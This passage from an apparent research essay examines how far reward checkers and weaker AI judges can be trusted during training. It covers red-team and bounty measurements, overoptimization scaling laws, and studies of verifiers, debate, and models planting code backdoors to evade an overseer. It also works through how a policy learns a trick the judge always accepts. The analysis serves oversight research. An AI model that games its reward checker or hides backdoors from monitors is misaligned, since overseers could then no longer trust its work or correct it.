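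The attacker's skill also grows during training. If a policy finds an exploit once in a million episodes, we could call that a margin of 20 bits against a single attempt. The margin shrinks by one bit each time training doubles the policy's chance of finding the exploit. In the earlier example of an exploit that needs five unusual choices, understanding the checker removes about 17 bits. By comparison, the engineering that cut the compute for sieving tenfold reduced RSA's margin by only about 3.3 bits.

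A margin in bits still fairly describes one exploit and one policy at one moment, but it is unreliable for forecasting the rest of a training run. A cryptographer can make a similar forecast for RSA because the attack stays the same while hardware and software improve at a measurable pace.

### What red teams and bounties measure

A natural substitute is to have a *red team*, made up of people or models, attack the checker and to record how much it spends before it succeeds. This can give an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack, and so on the safety margin, but not a lower bound. If a red team finds an exploit after spending $500, the cheapest attack costs at most $500. If it spends $500 and finds nothing, the cheapest attack could still cost $5, because a better attacker might see the exploit at once.

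Lu's run shows that factoring an 862-bit number costs at most $414,000, but nobody has proved that it couldn't be done for ten dollars. Cryptographers trust the larger figure because people have long searched for a shortcut without finding one, and a new grading script has no such history.

Red-team costs can still be useful if a developer measures them the same way across several generations of models. Suppose an older model finds its first exploit after spending $2,000, and a newer one after $30. The upper bound on C is now $30, and the cost of finding an exploit has fallen by a factor of about 67, or six bits. If the next model might improve by as much again, a checker that has survived only slightly more effort than the training run will use isn't safe. Two or three generations give only a rough guide, and a model that learns one new trick could improve by far more.

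The number of attempts needed to exploit a checker also depends on what the attackers know. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 made 159 attempts on the repaired KernelBench checkers without seeing their code and never succeeded. When it could see the code, it succeeded in about four out of five attempts. A developer might therefore estimate that an exploit takes more than 159 attempts if the code is hidden, but just over one on average if it is visible. Developers who publish such an estimate should state what the attackers could see.

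A *bug bounty*, a standing reward for reporting a flaw, seems to provide the missing lower bound. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using such rewards to measure security. If a company offers $100,000 and nobody claims it, presumably nobody who knows about the offer can find a flaw for much less than that. This inference holds only if skilled people have noticed the offer and prefer the reward to other uses of the flaw.

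The RSA challenge numbers tested this idea. RSA Security published the first list in 1991 and offered cash prizes for factoring them. When the contest ended in 2007, prizes of $75,000 for the 896-bit number and $200,000 for the 2,048-bit number were still unclaimed. At the prices in Lu's estimate, the 30 GPU-years needed to factor the 896-bit number would have cost roughly $900,000 in 2026, so the unclaimed $75,000 was a correct but weak lower bound on the cost. The prizes were an even worse guide to the relative difficulty of the two numbers, because the larger prize was less than three times the smaller while the work differed by a factor of about 35 billion.

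A bounty for breaking a reward checker would also need to motivate as much searching as the training run does. A $100,000 reward can't justify spending much more than $100,000 on the search, while training on a group of similar environments in a large run may cost many times that. A bounty that went unclaimed last year is weak evidence that the checker is secure now, because bounty hunters have access to better models and policies are built on them.

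### What overoptimization laws predict

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives one kind of formula that links training effort to the failure of a reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a reward checker that is itself a trained model. Human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, optimized policies against these proxies, and measured the gold score along the way. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

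They measured the amount of optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The *KL divergence* compares two policies. It takes answers from the trained policy and averages the logarithm of how much more likely training has made them. If d is the square root of this quantity, the change in the gold score under reinforcement learning was close to

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. For a simpler method called *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the formula was

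R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here the number of answers sampled, n, determines the KL divergence, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so a margin can be stated in compute. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and falls back to its starting level at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers. A developer who knew these constants could stop near 1,400. Larger proxy reward models had better constants, so the developer could also estimate the benefit of using one.

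Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) found the same general pattern in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They show that true reward rises and then falls as selection increases, across a broad class of methods that select answers by a proxy. They also give a procedure for finding the best amount of selection, but it needs some measurements of true reward, which are scarce for the tasks where a developer most needs a margin.

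The larger problem for binding is that these curves describe average quality. Suppose the untrained policy would use a certain exploit once in a trillion answers, and training raises this to one answer in a hundred. If everything else stays the same, the KL divergence is only

0.01 × ln(10¹⁰) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.22,

so d is about 0.47. With the constants above, that is far to the left of the peak, where the curve predicts that more training improves the answers. The average may indeed improve if the other 99% get slightly better. But over a billion episodes, a policy like this would cause ten million false acceptances.

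Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a stronger version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a proxy occasionally makes extremely large errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence, with an average true reward no higher than the starting policy's. Whether real reward models make such errors often enough is an empirical question. Either way, a limit on KL divergence doesn't bind a policy unless the developer also knows something about the checker's rarest mistakes.

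Overoptimization laws are therefore useful for deciding when to stop training against a learned reward model, but they don't give a value of δ. They also depend on the curve continuing smoothly. If a policy discovers an entirely new exploit, the constants fitted to its earlier behaviour no longer apply.

### What a margin statement would contain

A defensible statement of the margin first defines the game: the version of the checker, what counts as a false acceptance, and everything the policy can read, change or run. It then gives the policy's budget as the number of scored episodes, the compute available in each, and any attempts the policy can make that the checker does not observe. Unobserved attempts need to be counted because they can let a policy defeat a 40-bit guarantee in less than twenty minutes.

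Next comes whatever the developer can prove. For a policy that submits long computations made of many human judgements, it might read:

*The checker asks 76 questions, chosen by a hardware random number generator after the policy has fixed its record. An accepted wrong output requires at least 31% false answers. Over a billion episodes, the chance that sampling misses any such record is below 0.001.*

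If the proof uses a hardness assumption, the statement should also give the problem, the size used, the best published attack and the compute that attack needs at that size. For example, "RSA-2048, about a trillion GPU-years by the number field sieve" is more informative than "protected by RSA."

The developer should report the tested parts, such as the sandbox and the code that runs the checker, separately from the proven part. For the tested parts, the developer can report which people and models attacked them, whether the attackers saw the code, how much they spent, and the cost of the cheapest exploit they found. Combining these results with the proven part into one number of bits would be misleading, because one red team's failure to find an exploit doesn't establish a probability bound for every policy. Most coding environments and nearly all open-ended tasks have only tested parts.

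Finally, the statement needs conditions under which it lapses, such as a change to the checker or the publication of an attack that needs less compute. The tested part should also lapse as soon as the policy becomes better at finding exploits than the strongest attacker in the test, which could happen partway through training.

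## How often weak judges accept bad work from stronger models

When no part of a checker is proven, its developer can still measure how often it is wrong. The usual method is to give the judge tasks with known answers, hide those answers from it, and count the bad answers it accepts. Several recent studies have done this with weak judges, or compared the judges' choices with experts'. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy also learns from the judge's verdicts, so a measured error rate means little unless we know whether anyone had optimized the work to please that judge.

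### A smaller model questions a larger one

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, adapted the format of interactive proofs to ordinary language models. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the most doubtful claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. Most experiments allowed up to 12 verifier turns, and an answer counted as accepted only if the prover had never changed it.

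The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. On GPQA, between 84% and 98% of the accepted answers were correct, but this partly reflects how often the prover was right to begin with. The share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted is a more useful measure for a reward checker. The table gives this share, derived from the published rates, and the share of right answers accepted.

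| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 5% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 52% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 39% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 65% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 33% | 23% |

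The first row shows one of the best recent results for weak judges. GPT-5.4-mini, a much smaller model than GPT-5.4, accepted only two of about 44 wrong answers, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. With so few wrong answers tested, the true rate of accepting them could easily be two or three times as high.

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a verifier can catch some errors without knowing the answer. In a long chemistry calculation, for example, it can ask how one step follows from the previous one and expose a wrong sign. If the prover confidently states a falsehood, the verifier needs some knowledge of the subject.

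Haiku often lacked that knowledge on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues think the model challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. This is a bad way for a reward checker to fail, because the policy would earn the most reward on questions the checker knows least about.

None of these provers had trained against its verifier. Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer, and warn that a strategic prover could defeat the method. Zhang and colleagues later added two stress tests in which they told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. This is a harder test than catching honest mistakes, but the prover still had no chance to learn which false defences worked.

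### Judging across a gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge's success depends on its own ability and its opponent's. They tested up to 14 language models in four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They rated the models' skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots.

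In the debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who couldn't see the source material picked a winner. The game used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of the four, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because debate sets the two sides against each other.

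They then used lines fitted to these results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the judge were 400 points weaker than the model it oversaw. They allowed the judge to work in stages, first overseeing a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee a stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each succeed 80% of the time, for example, would all succeed only about 51% of the time. With the best number of stages, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who picked a side at random.

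The estimated success rate generally falls as the gap widens, and for debate it approaches 50%. But the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the 400-point figure is an extrapolation. Because the debaters' skill hardly changed with their general ability, the low estimate mostly reflects how weak the judge is. That is a reason to use a better judge, but it doesn't show that stronger debaters defeat a competent one.

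Another game is closer to checking code in training. A model took a working program and added a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that the usual tests don't catch but that produces a wrong output on an input the model has chosen. The overseer read the program five times and decided by majority vote whether it contained a backdoor. Stronger models won this game more often, and the estimated success rate for an overseer 400 points weaker was 10%.

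Stronger models got those wins by writing working backdoors more often. More encouragingly, their working backdoors were no better at escaping detection. Engels and colleagues caution that these backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, whereas a real attack could be spread over many files.

The attackers could try up to five times to make a backdoor work, but they never found out whether the overseer had caught it. Feedback would have helped them a lot. If an overseer misses one working backdoor in ten, an attacker who can submit 20 independent versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that training models to attack would be more realistic than instructing them to, but many of the models they tested were proprietary and couldn't be trained this way.

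### Choosing between research proposals

Open-ended research has no answer key, so the closest substitute is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

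Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models ranged down to about 41%. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely above chance and no other model was clearly above it. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort.

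The human figure should also be read with care, because it covers only pairs with a clear favourite. When the researchers first compared proposals written for the same question, they agreed 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to different expectations about how experiments would turn out and different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels in the final test. A developer who trained a reward checker on opinions like these would struggle to tell which of its verdicts were mistakes.

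Unlike the other studies, *TASTE* used work that a model had already selected for quality. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question and kept the best from each group of four. An AI agent reduced the remaining 20 to three, partly by how closely they resembled human-written proposals, and a model then chose the best of ten polished versions of each. This selection is far weaker than training, but it would tend to remove proposals with faults that a model can recognise. That may partly explain why other models found the final proposals so hard to tell apart, while people could still see differences.

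The models' mistakes also followed patterns that a policy could exploit. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. A policy trained against such a judge could earn more reward by repeating the question's wording than by finding a better idea.

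Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the instructions helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. Models given examples often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked, and a policy could learn to satisfy rules like that too.

### Error rates before and after training

The same measured error rate can lead to opposite results once a policy trains on the judge's verdicts. Suppose a developer repeatedly samples answers, keeps those the judge accepts, and trains the policy to produce answers in the same proportions as the kept set. At first, half the answers are right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones.

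If that 1% is a random selection, wrong answers make up about 1% of the policy's output after one round of training and almost none after two.

Now suppose the 1% consists of a single trick that the judge always accepts. The other wrong answers disappear in the first round, but the judge accepts the trick more often than it accepts right answers, because it rejects a tenth of those. The ratio of tricks to right answers starts at 1 to 100, and each round multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After 44 rounds, the policy uses the trick more often than it answers correctly.

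A stricter judge can make this worse. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 54% of right answers. If a judge accepted right answers at that rate on all tasks and still missed the trick, the policy would cheat more than half the time after eight rounds. Real training is more complicated, since it adjusts behaviour task by task and the policy can also get better at honest work. But the example shows that a low error rate on ordinary work is not an estimate of δ in the definition of binding, because that definition also covers a policy that always uses the trick.

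Developers can partly distinguish occasional errors from consistent ones by showing the judge the same wrong answer several times. A policy gains little from repeating an answer that the judge rejects nine times and accepts once, but it can learn to give an answer that the judge accepts every time. The biases in *TASTE* are at least partly consistent. The overoptimization experiments with learned reward models show that training does find consistent errors.

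These studies partly support the optimists' view of checking in practice. A weaker model caught nearly all of a stronger one's wrong answers on science questions, and working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect. A reviewer often needs less skill than an author when the question has a definite answer and the reviewer knows the subject. The sceptics have a stronger case on open-ended research, where the judges performed near chance and experts often disagreed about which work was good.

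Neither side can use these results to predict how reliable a weak judge would be during training. A developer could test this more directly by training a policy on a weak judge's verdicts, using questions with an answer key. The developer would keep the key out of the reward and use it only to count the wrong answers the judge accepted as training went on. Google DeepMind's experiment on debate training, which examined how a policy exploited a model judge on mathematics tasks, comes closest to this. For tasks without an answer key, experts would need to assess samples of accepted work throughout training, because a sample taken at the start would miss tricks the policy learned later.
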